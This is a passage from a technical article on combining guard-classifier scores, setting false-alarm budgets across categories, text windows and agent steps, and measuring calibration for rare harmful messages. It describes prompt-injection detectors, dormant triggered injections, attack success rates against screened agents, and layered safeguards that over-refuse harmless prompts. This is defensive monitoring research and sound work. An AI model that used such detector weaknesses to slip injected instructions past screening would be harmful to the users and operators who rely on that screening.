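| Link to an address on a second blocklist | 3.0 |
| Link to an address ending in .biz | 2.0 |
| No real name in the sender field | 1.0 |
| No recipient in the header | 0.1 |
| Statistical filter undecided (0.52) | 0.0 |

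The report makes it easy to see why the filter blocked the message, but it also shows a weakness of adding points. Both blocklist tests matched the same address, a misspelling of Western Union that ended in .biz, so 9.1 of the 10.2 points came from a single link. The filter was right to block this message, but if one blocklist had listed an honest business by mistake and the other had copied the entry, the filter would have counted the same mistake twice.

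The same issue arises when a filter combines probabilities. Suppose that n pieces of evidence each yield an estimate p_i of the probability that a message is spam, and that p_0 is the share of spam overall. If the pieces of evidence are independent among spam messages and also among legitimate ones, Bayes' rule gives

logit(p) = logit(p_1) + … + logit(p_n) − (n − 1) logit(p_0).

This is the naive Bayes rule. It subtracts the logit of p_0 because each estimate already includes the overall share of spam, which should count only once. The independence it assumes seldom holds. Cormack gives the example of "Viagra" and "sildenafil", two names for one drug. E-mails that contain one are much more likely to contain the other, whether or not they are spam, so the second word adds little evidence.

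In the example in the first section, a flag raises the odds of an attack from 1:999 to 90:999, a probability of 8%. Suppose a second classifier with the same recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 1% also flags the message. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the odds rise by another factor of 90 to 8,100:999, or 89%. Out of 100,000 messages, both would flag 81 attacks and only about 10 harmless messages. But if the second classifier learned from the same data and makes the same mistakes, both flag the same 90 attacks and 999 harmless messages. The probability then stays at 8%, but naive Bayes would still give 89%.

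Correlated evidence makes the combined score too extreme because the rule adds the same logit contribution more than once. It can also make the score too low, so an attack that two classifiers both miss looks safer than the evidence supports. Cormack adds that naive Bayes filters often make adequate decisions at a threshold of 0.5 even when their probabilities are far off. Double counting pushes a score away from the starting point but often leaves it on the correct side of 0.5. This doesn't much help an operator who wants to set a threshold at a particular probability.

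When two pieces of evidence measure the same thing, it makes more sense to average their logits than to add them. Cormack compares both methods on a small example that estimates the probability of spam from how often the word "enron" appears in the header and body of e-mails sent to that company. Naive Bayes, which adds the logits, gave the more extreme estimate in all six combinations. It was closer to the true share of spam in four of them, and averaging was closer in the other two. The estimates came from only 18 messages, so this count means little, but the example shows that averaging can be too cautious.

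### Robinson's use of Fisher's method

Many filters sold as "Bayesian" in fact use a technique by Gary Robinson, a software developer. It borrows a test by the statistician Ronald Fisher for combining the results of independent experiments. If n independent p-values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no effect, then

X² = −2 (ln p_1 + … + ln p_n)

follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Robinson put the spam probabilities f_i of a message's words in place of the p-values and ran the test in both directions:

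H = P(χ²_2n ≥ −2 Σ ln f_i)

S = P(χ²_2n ≥ −2 Σ ln(1 − f_i))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2.

H is close to 0 when the message contains strong signs of legitimate mail, and S is close to 0 when it contains strong signs of spam. The final score I is near 1 for clear spam, near 0 for clearly legitimate mail, and near 0.5 when both kinds of evidence are strong or both are weak.

The method handles conflicting evidence differently from naive Bayes. For example, a message might contain three words with spam probabilities of 0.99 and two with 0.01. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, naive Bayes gives 0.99, because the two words at 0.01 cancel two of those at 0.99 and leave one. Robinson's score, I, is 0.52, which a filter can treat as "unsure". I is useful as a score, but it is not a calibrated probability, because the spam probabilities of words are neither independent nor evenly distributed.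 Repeated evidence still pushes it towards 0 or 1.

Both methods combine evidence about *one* question, whether the message is spam. Category scores concern different questions, so neither method gives meaningful results when applied to them. A fraud score of 0.05 is no evidence that a message is free of violence, but both methods would count it as evidence that the message is harmless. For the thriller page, Robinson's method returns 0.02, well below the lower bound of 0.30. Naive Bayes returns 0.0006 if p_0 is 0.5 and more than 0.9999 if p_0 is 0.001. Both methods are suitable for combining several classifiers that detect the same attack.

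### Learned combiners

Instead of assuming how the scores depend on each other, an operator can fit the rule to labelled messages. Logistic regression is the standard choice:

logit(p) = b + β_1 logit(s_1) + … + β_n logit(s_n).

Cormack points out that for several estimates of one event, this formula includes naive Bayes (every β equal to 1) and the average of logits (the β adding up to 1). The fitted weights can also fall anywhere between the two. If two scores usually rise together, the fit divides the weight between them, which avoids most of the double counting. Category scores can go into the same formula, because the fit only needs to find how they relate to the label "harmful".

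Seewald refitted SpamAssassin's points with linear regression and trained its statistical filter on the messages that the regression got wrong. With the default points and no trained statistical filter, SpamAssassin missed 65% of the spam in his test. A trained statistical filter reduced this to 9.5%, and his full procedure reduced it to between 1.5% and 2.7%, with about as few false alarms. Spam made up 94% of the mail at his institute, so the results are weak evidence about rare attacks. However, two of the failures in his experiments also apply to guard classifiers.

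When Seewald fitted the points only to his own mail, the filter flagged 2.5% of one colleague's legitimate mail and 1.2% of another's, compared with 0.4% and 0.1% for the default points with the statistical filter. The regression had learned what his own legitimate mail looked like. An operator who fits a combiner to a public benchmark similarly risks flagging legitimate traffic, such as questions from nurses or programmers.

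The other failure came from using the same messages twice. When Seewald trained the statistical filter on a colleague's legitimate mail and then fitted the points to that same mail, false alarms on the rest of the mailbox rose in all three cases, from 0.8% to 1.2% in the largest. The two smaller mailboxes are too small for their differences to be strong evidence. A plausible explanation is that the filter looked more reliable than it was on messages it had been trained on, so the regression gave it too much weight. A combiner should be trained on messages that the guard classifier wasn't trained on.

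Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, build a combiner with a more explicit structure. It takes the category scores p_i and a separate score u for "unsafe", together with logical rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe" and "intent to self-harm implies self-harm". Each rule has a weight. The combiner goes through every possible assignment of yes and no to the categories and to "unsafe", and gives each assignment the value

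(product of the probabilities of its answers) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies).

The final probability is the total value of the assignments with "unsafe" divided by the total value of all assignments. In the paper's example, this raises the score from 0.48 to 0.63.

If the only rules are of the form "category i implies unsafe", with weights w_i, the calculation simplifies to

odds(unsafe) = u/(1 − u) × 1/(1 − p_1(1 − e^(−w_1))) × … × 1/(1 − p_n(1 − e^(−w_n))).

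A weight of 0 leaves a category out, and a positive weight lets it raise the odds but never lower them. As the weights grow, the product of the factors approaches 1/((1 − p_1) … (1 − p_n)), whose denominator is the same product used in noisy-OR. If the thriller page has a separate score of u = 0.40, the result is 0.51 with all weights at 1 and approaches 0.58 as the weights grow. This version therefore still treats the category scores as independent evidence, and only rules that link categories to each other can correct for overlap.

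Because of those links, the exact calculation takes a lot of computation. The number of assignments doubles with each category. With the "unsafe" label included, OpenAI's 13 categories give 16,384 assignments and PGuard's 29 give more than a billion. Kang and Li reduce the computation by grouping related categories and working through one group at a time. They also fitted the weights on simulated scores alone, and report that these weights performed about as well as weights learned from labelled messages. This might suit an operator with few labelled attacks, but simulated scores can't be used to find out whether a particular category is unreliable on the operator's own traffic.

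### A separate safe/unsafe output with overrides

Some guard classifiers have a separate output that predicts whether a message is "safe" or "unsafe" overall. It is trained on labels for whether a message is harmful in any way, so it needs no assumptions about how the categories depend on each other. But it can contradict the category scores, and the operator needs a rule for those cases.

GLiGuard, the small classifier by Zaratiana and colleagues, resolves such conflicts with overrides. If the separate output is "safe" but the model names a harm category, the verdict changes to "unsafe". A harm category can't change an "unsafe" verdict to "safe". An optional second override does the same for jailbreak strategies. For responses, another override changes the verdict to "safe" if the model detects a refusal.

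Overrides towards "unsafe" can only increase recall, and the price is more false alarms. The team measured the balance on five sets of prompts (all values are F1 in percent):

| Rule | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate output only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| With harm override | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
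| With jailbreak override | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| With both overrides | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

The team chose the harm override because it had the best average. The 0.7-point gain came almost entirely from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which consist largely of clearly harmful or adversarial prompts, so high recall raises the score. On OpenAI's dataset, which has many borderline cases, the override lowered the score by 4 points. On responses, the override left the average unchanged at 82.7. An operator whose traffic is almost entirely harmless should give more weight to the loss on OpenAI's dataset than to the average, and might do better with the separate output alone.

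The override can also make a page unsafe when every harm score is far below GLiGuard's threshold of 0.5 for accepting a harm label. If no label reaches 0.5, the model picks the one with the highest score, and "benign" is one of the possible labels. Suppose the thriller page had these four scores and a "benign" score of 0.25. The model would pick prompt injection at 0.30, and the override would make the page unsafe.

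The refusal override can reduce recall. A response can open with a refusal and then give the harmful instructions anyway, and if the model labels it a refusal, the verdict becomes "safe".

### Comparing the rules

The rules differ in how much labelled data they need, how easily an operator can explain a decision, and what happens when one category scores too high.

| Rule | Labelled data needed | Explanation of a flag | One category scores too high |
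|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Enough to set one threshold | The top category | It takes over whenever it is highest |
| Separate thresholds | Harmful and harmless examples for every category | The category that crossed its threshold | The operator can raise that one threshold |
| Noisy-OR | Enough to calibrate every category and set one threshold | Contributions from all categories | Every message gets a higher score |
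| Weighted sum | Enough to set or fit a weight for each category | A list of points | The category's weight limits the damage |
| Learned combiner | The most, ideally from production | A list of points if linear, otherwise harder | The fit discounts it, if the fault was there during fitting |
| Separate output with overrides | Many examples to train the output, few for the overrides | The output or the category that overrode it | It can force the verdict |

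The effect of a faulty score also depends on the size of the error. Suppose a harmless message should score 0.01 in all four categories, but its fraud score is too high by 0.10. The maximum rises to 0.11, and noisy-OR rises from 0.04 to 0.14. Neither reaches a threshold of 0.5, but an operator who uses noisy-OR with a low threshold would see many more flags. If the fraud score sticks at 0.60, both rules flag every message. An equally weighted average of the harmless message's four scores rises only to about 0.16, but the average for a real attack that scores 0.95 in one category and almost nothing in the others would also be low, at about 0.25.

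Getting enough data is harder when attacks are rare. A common, rough guideline for regression is to have ten examples of the rarer class per fitted coefficient. For 29 categories and a constant, that means 300 harmful messages. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an operator would have to label about 300,000 randomly chosen messages to find them. Setting a separate threshold for each category doesn't avoid the problem, because each category needs its own harmful examples, and some categories are much rarer than others.

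With few labelled attacks, a single threshold on the maximum category score is a reasonable starting point, provided that the operator doesn't treat the maximum as a probability. Harmless production messages are easy to collect and are enough to find categories that score too high and raise those categories' thresholds. With more labelled messages, the operator can fit a function that estimates the share of harmful messages from the maximum, which needs far fewer coefficients than combining all the scores. Logistic regression on all the scores is worthwhile once there are enough labelled attacks to show that it catches more of them than the maximum does at the same false-positive rate.

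## How false alarms add up over categories, text windows and agent steps

When a system flags a message as soon as any category reaches its threshold, every category is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose that N tests each flag a share a of harmless messages. If their errors are independent, a harmless message passes all of them with probability (1 − a)^N, so the combined false-positive rate is

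1 − (1 − a)^N.

If each category has a false alarm rate of a = 1% and false alarms are independent across categories, the combined rate is 3.9% for four categories and 25% for a classifier with 29, such as PGuard. In traffic of 100,000 messages with 100 attacks, a 25% rate produces about 25,000 false alarms. Precision would be 0.4% even if the system caught every attack.

Without independence, the combined rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates, N × a, the same limits as for the any-category probability. For 29 categories at 1% each, the limits are 1% and 29%. Assuming independence gives 25%, which is close to the upper limit, and the gap narrows as the rates fall. At 0.1% per category, independence gives 2.86% and the sum is 2.9%, so at low rates assuming independence is almost the same as assuming the worst case.

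The overall false alarm rate is lower than the sum of the category rates if the same unusual messages trigger several tests. A page of a thriller might be flagged for violence, self-harm and fraud, but it counts as one false alarm. The overall rate equals the sum if each test wrongly flags different messages, for example if the self-harm test flags nurses' questions and the hacking test flags programmers' questions. Extra tests also raise recall, but an attack usually belongs to only a few categories, so most of the tests can add false alarms without helping to catch it.

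### Long documents scored in windows

Many guard classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once. A common solution is to cut a long document into windows, score each one and use the highest score. The number of tests then grows with the length of the document. Classifiers that check a response while the model writes it have the same problem. In its experiments, *PGuard* computed a score every ten tokens, which makes 50 tests for a 500-token response.

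Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, analysed this effect in DeFuse, a small detector they built for prompt injections that lie dormant until the user says something like "thanks". DeFuse scores windows of 15 words, moving forward five words at a time. A 2,000-word document with an attack inserted has 402 windows. If each window has a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives 98% for the document. To hold a document of N windows to a rate A, each window needs a rate of

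1 − (1 − A)^(1/N).

For A = 1% and N = 402, that is 0.0025%, or one false alarm in 40,000 windows.

The team also measured the effect on text from Hillary Clinton's e-mails, with 500 harmless and 500 injected documents at each length and a fixed threshold of 0.5. The last column below shows the formula's result for a rate of 2% per window. The window counts are for harmless documents, which have four fewer windows than injected ones.

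| Words | Windows | AUROC | Measured false-positive rate | Formula with 2% per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.0000 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 1.0000 | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 18 | 0.9999 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 0.9997 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 0.9996 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 0.9986 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 0.9978 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The fit is surprisingly good, given that neighbouring windows share ten of their fifteen words and so can't be independent. This is probably because false alarms come in clusters of adjacent windows. The 2% would then be roughly the rate at which new clusters begin, and the document's false-alarm rate would still grow with length in the same way.

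The AUROC hardly falls as documents get longer because it compares documents of the same length. A longer harmless document has a higher maximum score, but the window with the attack usually scores higher still. At 2,000 words, a threshold that flagged none of the 500 harmless documents still caught 96.8% of the attacks. Catching every attack, however, meant flagging 0.2% of harmless documents at 20 words and 29.6% at 2,000.

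A threshold set on short documents can produce far more false positives on long ones. One threshold, set on e-mails from the company Enron to give a false-positive rate of 5%, produced 5.8% on other Enron e-mails, 46.0% on Wikipedia articles and 83.9% on government reports, which have about 1,335 windows each. With all documents cut to 100 words and the threshold set again on Enron e-mails, the rates ranged from 3.6% to 8.5%. An operator can therefore keep the detector and raise the threshold for longer documents.

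Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the increase in false positives to the number of windows, not the type of text. The number of windows explains most of the increase, but perhaps not all of it. Ordinary web pages had a false-positive rate of 17.7%, three times that of the Enron e-mails, although a typical page had 40 windows and a typical e-mail 38. A few very long pages might account for the difference, or web text might resemble attacks more often.

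Sometimes no threshold gives a false-alarm rate close to a strict target. On tool outputs from a simulated agent, DeFuse gave 4.5% of harmless outputs a score of at least 0.9999. The threshold-selection procedure found no threshold near its 1% target and fell back to one with a false-alarm rate of 0.10%. At that setting, 25.8% of attacks got the agent to carry out the attacker's action, compared with 34.3% without a detector. Allowing 5% false alarms reduced the attack success rate to 3.0%.

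### Agents whose every tool output is screened

An agent may read dozens of tool outputs during one task. If the detector flags a harmless output, the system either drops it or stops and asks a person, and in both cases the task may fail. The share of tasks with at least one false alarm therefore matters more to the user than the share of outputs that are falsely flagged.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* measures both for fifteen prompt injection detectors. Zhuowen Liu, who ran the study, replayed the correct tool calls that two agent benchmarks provide for each task, without using a language model. Nobody had inserted an attack, so every tool output was harmless. AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, banking and chat, supplied 339 outputs from 97 tasks. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, supplied 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks. The table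 shows eight of the detectors at their default thresholds.

| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks with a flag | τ-bench: outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
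| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

One of the outputs that PIGuard flagged was a confirmation that read "Password updated." PIGuard gave it a score of 1.00.

AgentDojo's tasks have 3.5 outputs on average. If errors were independent, PIGuard's false alarm rate of 29.5% per output would become roughly 70% per task, somewhat above the measured 59.8% (95% interval 51% to 70%). Detectors differ in how much their false alarms cluster within tasks. The percentages imply that Prompt Guard 1 flagged 108 outputs in 52 tasks, while ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 outputs in 67 tasks. An operator choosing between these two by their rate per output would pick the one that interrupts more tasks. ProtectAI v1's 12 false alarms fell in 12 different tasks, the most they could affect.

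*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) recorded an agent that operates a desktop computer and took about 19 steps per task, with a limit of 100. If a detector screened every step with a 1% false-positive rate, and false positives were independent across steps, it would interrupt 17% of harmless 19-step tasks and 63% of harmless 100-step tasks.

Raising the threshold helps only if the detector still catches attacks there. At a false-positive rate of 1% per output, Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections, Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% and PIGuard 2.1%. PIGuard had caught 95.1% at the same rate on BIPIA, an older benchmark of injections in e-mails, tables and code answers. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, so it had learned from text of the same form. (All these recall figures are probably too high for real use, since Liu chose each threshold on the test data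 and the attacks didn't adapt to the detector.)

A low false-positive rate on ordinary prose also does not predict a low rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of e-mails. The format of tool outputs explains part of the difference between them and prose. On a related set of AgentDojo outputs, removing the field names lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall at the default threshold. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the injections.

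### Dividing a false-alarm budget

An operator can instead set a maximum share A of harmless messages that the whole system may flag, then divide it among the categories. The simplest division allows each of N categories a false-alarm rate of A/N. The combined rate then can't exceed A, however the errors depend on each other. For A = 1% and 29 categories, assuming independence would raise the limit per category only from 0.0345% to 0.0347%.

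An equal division allows as many false alarms for mild insults as for help with weapons. To weight categories by harm, the operator gives each category i a share w_i of the budget, with the shares adding up to 1, and sets its false-alarm rate to w_i × A. With a budget of 1,000 false alarms a day, prompt injection might get 500, self-harm 300, and violence and fraud 100 each.

Harm alone is not quite the right guide, because extra false alarms buy more recall in some categories than in others. If a classifier already catches nearly every self-harm message, a larger allowance there is wasted. If the categories' messages and false alarms don't overlap, the best division is the one at which

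harm of a missed message × prevalence × extra recall per extra false alarm

is equal across all categories that receive part of the budget. As long as one category has a higher value than another, moving some of the budget to it prevents more harm. Finding this point takes harmful examples from every category, which many operators don't have.

Both divisions leave part of the budget unused when false alarms overlap. The operator can recover that part by running the combined rule on harmless messages and counting how many it flags. This needs no assumption about independence, because each message counts once no matter how many categories flag it.

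The operator can keep the chosen weights while doing this. For each message and category, let u_i be the share of harmless messages that score at least as high in that category. The rule flags a message if u_i ≤ w_i × c for any category, where c sets the strictness of the whole system. Setting c = A always keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget. If the rule then flags only 0.6% of harmless messages and the budget is 1%, the operator can raise c until the measured share reaches 1%, which increases recall in every category. Measuring such low rates requires a large sample of harmless messages.

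If attacks are rare enough, unlabelled production traffic can be used in place of harmless messages to estimate the false-positive rate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the share of all messages flagged exceeds the false-positive rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. That error is tolerable if the target false-positive rate is 1%, but too large if the target is 0.05%.

The same approach works for documents and agent runs. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring agents, records the highest score in each calibration run and sets the threshold from the distribution of these maxima. For a false-alarm budget of 1%, the threshold is the estimated score that only 1% of good runs ever exceed, plus a margin for sampling error. This works however the scores within a run depend on each other.

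*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method for runs of unknown length. It keeps a running score that compares how probable the verifier's outputs so far are in failed runs and in successful runs. If the score starts at 1 and its expected next value in a successful run is never higher than its current value, the chance that it ever reaches 1/A in a successful run is at most A. For a false-alarm budget of 1%, the alarm goes off at a score of 100. The guarantee is exact only if the probabilities are right, and in practice the operator has to estimate them.

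Kumar and colleagues tested a false-alarm limit for whole runs on 361 desktop tasks. Their monitor adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated changes of approach, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold set using only successful runs. With the limit at 10%, it raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs and detected 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. These were ordinary failures, not attacks, and the limit is guaranteed only for runs like those used to set the threshold.

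The operator has to measure the system as assembled because false alarms from different safeguards can overlap. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards one at a time around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, using 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. The system refused between 8% and 39% of the prompts, depending on the safeguard. Across the seven configurations, 60% of the prompts were refused at least once, well below the 81% expected if the refusals were independent. Part of this overlap comes from the model itself, which refused 8% of the prompts without any safeguard.

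But with all seven safeguards in place, the system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that it hadn't refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads. One adds a system prompt that encourages refusals, and the other takes a vote over altered copies of the user's prompt. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The formulas for combining separate rates don't cover such interactions, because they assume that adding one test doesn't change the others' results.

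The harmless messages also have to resemble the operator's own traffic. With the same 29 thresholds, one version of PGuard flagged 0.24% of prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and 7.43% from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some WildChat prompts may be harmful, so some of these flags may be correct. Still, if an operator had chosen these thresholds to just meet a limit on the flag rate for Alpaca, the rate on WildChat would have been about thirty times that limit.

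## Measuring calibration when almost every label is negative

An operator can keep to a false-alarm budget with any score that ranks messages well, but noisy-OR and expected harm require calibrated probabilities. To check calibration, the operator needs labelled messages and a measure of the gap between predicted and observed frequencies.

A single message can't show whether a score of 0.30 was right, because it either is an attack or isn't. The operator has to group messages with similar scores and compare those scores with the share that were attacks. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten groups in this way. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

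The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. Divide the range of scores into M bins. For bin m, let n_m be the number of messages, s_m their mean score and y_m the share that really belongs to the category. With N messages in total,

ECE = (n_1/N) |y_1 − s_1| + … + (n_M/N) |y_M − s_M|.

Here is an invented test of a prompt injection score on 1,000 messages:

| Score | Messages | Mean score | Share of injections | Gap | Weighted gap |
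|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 750 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.05. This classifier is overconfident because its low scores are too low and its high scores are too high. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) reports the two directions separately. In the table, scores that are too high contribute 0.035 and scores that are too low contribute 0.015. The distinction is useful for a guard classifier because scores that are too high tend to cause false alarms, while scores that are too low tend to cause missed attacks.

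### Four things to calibrate

When a message has several category scores, the operator has four possible targets. The table lists each one for the thriller page, which scores 0.30 for prompt injection, 0.20 for violence, 0.10 for self-harm and 0.05 for fraud. The last two rows assume, as noisy-OR does, that the categories are independent.

| Target | What calibration would mean |
|---|---|
| Each category's score | Of all messages that score 0.20 for violence, 20% are violent |
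| Highest score | Of all messages whose highest score is 0.30, 30% belong to the category with that score |
| Full set of labels | Of all messages with a 48% probability of having no label, 48% have none, and likewise for the other 15 combinations |
| Any-category probability | Of all messages with a combined score of 0.52, 52% are harmful |

According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), most studies measure the calibration of the highest score. That makes sense when exactly one class is right, but for a guard classifier it can count a good decision as an error. If the thriller page scores highest for prompt injection but turns out to be fraud, the category is wrong even though blocking the page was correct. Calibrating every category also doesn't guarantee that the highest score is calibrated, as the two-category counterexample in *Labels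 in Extremes* showed.

The full set of labels is the most demanding target and the least practical. Thirteen categories have 8,192 possible combinations, most of which never occur in a test set, and a prediction that gets twelve of thirteen labels right counts as wrong. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with 8,930 medical codes. A classifier that gave 0.99 probability to the correct answer for every code would give the correct set a probability of 0.99^8930, or about 10^−39.

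A decision to block depends on the any-category probability. Its calibration is simple to measure because "harmful or harmless" is a yes-or-no question, so the ECE formula applies directly to the combined score. This score can be poorly calibrated even when the score for each category is well calibrated. Suppose the only uncertainty about pages like the thriller is whether they are fiction. All four category scores can then be exactly right, each with an ECE of 0, while noisy-OR returns 0.52 instead of 0.30 and has an ECE of 0.22.

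### How easy negatives hide the error

Adding 99,000 recipes, homework questions and other harmless messages to the invented test lowers the prevalence from 15.5% to 0.155%, which is closer to real traffic. If the classifier scores each added message at practically 0, the ECE drops from 0.05 to 0.0005, even though the 250 messages that score above 0.25 are exactly as badly calibrated as before.

For a rare category, a tiny ECE is no evidence that the classifier works, because a classifier that detects nothing can have one too. One that always outputs the prevalence, 0.00155, has an ECE of 0, although it gives an attack and a recipe the same score. One that always outputs 0 has an ECE of 0.00155.

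Ullah and colleagues encountered this problem with Eurlex, a collection of legal documents with 3,956 possible labels. An average document has about five of them, so the average label applies to 0.13% of documents, much like the attacks in the example. For a classifier called Renee, they calculated an ECE of 0.05 over all labels, which they describe as almost perfect, and 9.25% over the five highest-scoring labels of each document. The paper doesn't state the unit of the first figure, but it is probably also percent. If so, the error over the five highest-scoring labels is 185 times the overall error.

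Restricting the measurement to the highest-scoring labels works for Eurlex because nearly every document has several labels, so the top five are plausible candidates. It would help much less with a guard classifier, because if 99.9% of messages belong to no category, even the highest-scoring category is an easy negative for almost every message.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) suggests leaving out all predictions below a small cutoff, such as 0.01 or 0.001. In the example, a cutoff of 0.25 would give an ECE of 0.14 with or without the 99,000 extra messages. But the result depends heavily on the cutoff, and Henning and colleagues object that there is no obvious way to choose it. The cutoff also hides the worst failures. In the example, it would exclude the 30 of 155 attacks that score below 0.25.

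### Choosing the bins

The table's bins have equal width, so for a rare category almost all messages fall in the lowest bin and the others are nearly empty. Nixon and colleagues proposed bins with equal numbers of predictions, so that each gap is calculated from the same amount of data. They developed this for image classifiers, whose highest scores cluster near 1, but the scores for a rare category cluster near 0, and equal-count bins then hide even more of the miscalibration. If we divide the 100,000 messages into four bins of 25,000, three contain only easy negatives. The fourth contains the rest, with scores from almost 0 to 0.95. Its mean score is 0.0070 and its share of attacks is 0.0062, because the scores that are too high and too low largely cancel. The ECE therefore falls further, to 0.0002.

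Cancellation affects every kind of bin to some degree. Kumar, Liang and Ma prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that averaging scores within bins can hide calibration error but can't create it. They tested a recalibrated classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and measured an error of about 0.02 when they used 15 bins and at least twice that when they used more.

The proof assumes unlimited data, but in a small bin, chance alone produces a gap between the score and the share of attacks. If five messages all score 0.80 and that score is exactly right, the share of attacks among them can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and on average it will be 0.13 away from the score. So wide bins make a classifier look better than it is, and bins with few messages make it look worse. Lane recommends estimating the role of chance by bootstrapping, which means drawing many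 new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies. For a rare category, the variation depends mostly on how many messages get high scores, so the result can be very uncertain even with a test set of 100,000 messages.

Pooling the scores of all categories into the same bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that 100 messages score 0.30 for prompt injection and 10 of them are injections, while another 100 score 0.30 for violence and 50 of them are violent. The pooled bin looks perfectly calibrated because 60 of its 200 labels (30%) are positive, although both categories are off by 0.20. Nixon and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind on ImageNet. A recalibration method cut the ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, when they pooled the classes, but by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181, when they binned each class separately.

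An operator who computes a separate ECE for each category may still want an average, and then has to decide how much each category counts. Silva Filho and colleagues weight the categories equally. The study of bird sounds weights each class by its number of positive labels, which in a guard classifier would let common insults count for more than rare requests for weapons. Kumar, Liang and Ma allow weights based on importance, which for a guard classifier could reflect harm.

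### Binning positive and negative predictions separately

Henning and colleagues propose a scheme for multi-label tasks in which most labels are negative. For each label, they separate the positive predictions, which score at least 0.5, from the negative ones. They then divide each group into bins with equal numbers of predictions, normally five bins per group. If a group is too small to put at least five predictions in each bin, it gets fewer bins. The error is

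ECE_ML = (1/C) Σ_c (1/M_c) Σ_m |y_cm − s_cm|,

where C is the number of labels, M_c is the number of bins for label c, and y_cm and s_cm are the observed share and mean score in bin m of that label. The factor n_m/N from the original formula is gone, so every bin counts equally, however many predictions it holds.

With two bins per group, the 100,000 example messages give a very different result from before (assuming that the high scores are too high by 0.20 throughout):

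| Binning | Messages per bin | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 99,750, 100, 50 and 100 | 0.0005 |
| Equal count | 25,000 in each | 0.0002 |
| Positive and negative separately | 49,925 in each negative bin, 75 in each positive bin | 0.10 |

Another million recipes would leave the 0.10 practically unchanged.

Grouping messages by score, as the scheme does, matters because grouping them by true label makes even calibrated scores look miscalibrated. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested classifiers that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. They report that an overall ECE of about 2% concealed severe miscalibration for individual conditions, especially rare ones. Their warning about averages is sound, but they compute their measure for each condition separately for patients who have it and patients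 who don't. Among patients who have a condition, the observed share is always 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.30 shows a gap of 0.70. Some of the miscalibration they found must come from this way of grouping patients.

Henning and colleagues tested their scheme on RCV1, which has about 800,000 news articles and 103 topics, and MIMIC-III, which has about 53,000 medical notes and 8,930 codes. On RCV1's development set, 73% of the non-empty equal-width bins held ten predictions or fewer, compared with 22% under the new scheme. On MIMIC-III, the figures were 40% and 2%. Equal-count bins made frequent labels look worse calibrated than rare ones on both datasets, although classifiers usually do better on frequent labels. The new scheme removed this pattern on RCV1.

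They also compared ways of training a classifier when positive examples are scarce. These are the results for BERT, a small language model, on the RCV1 test set, with all values in percent:

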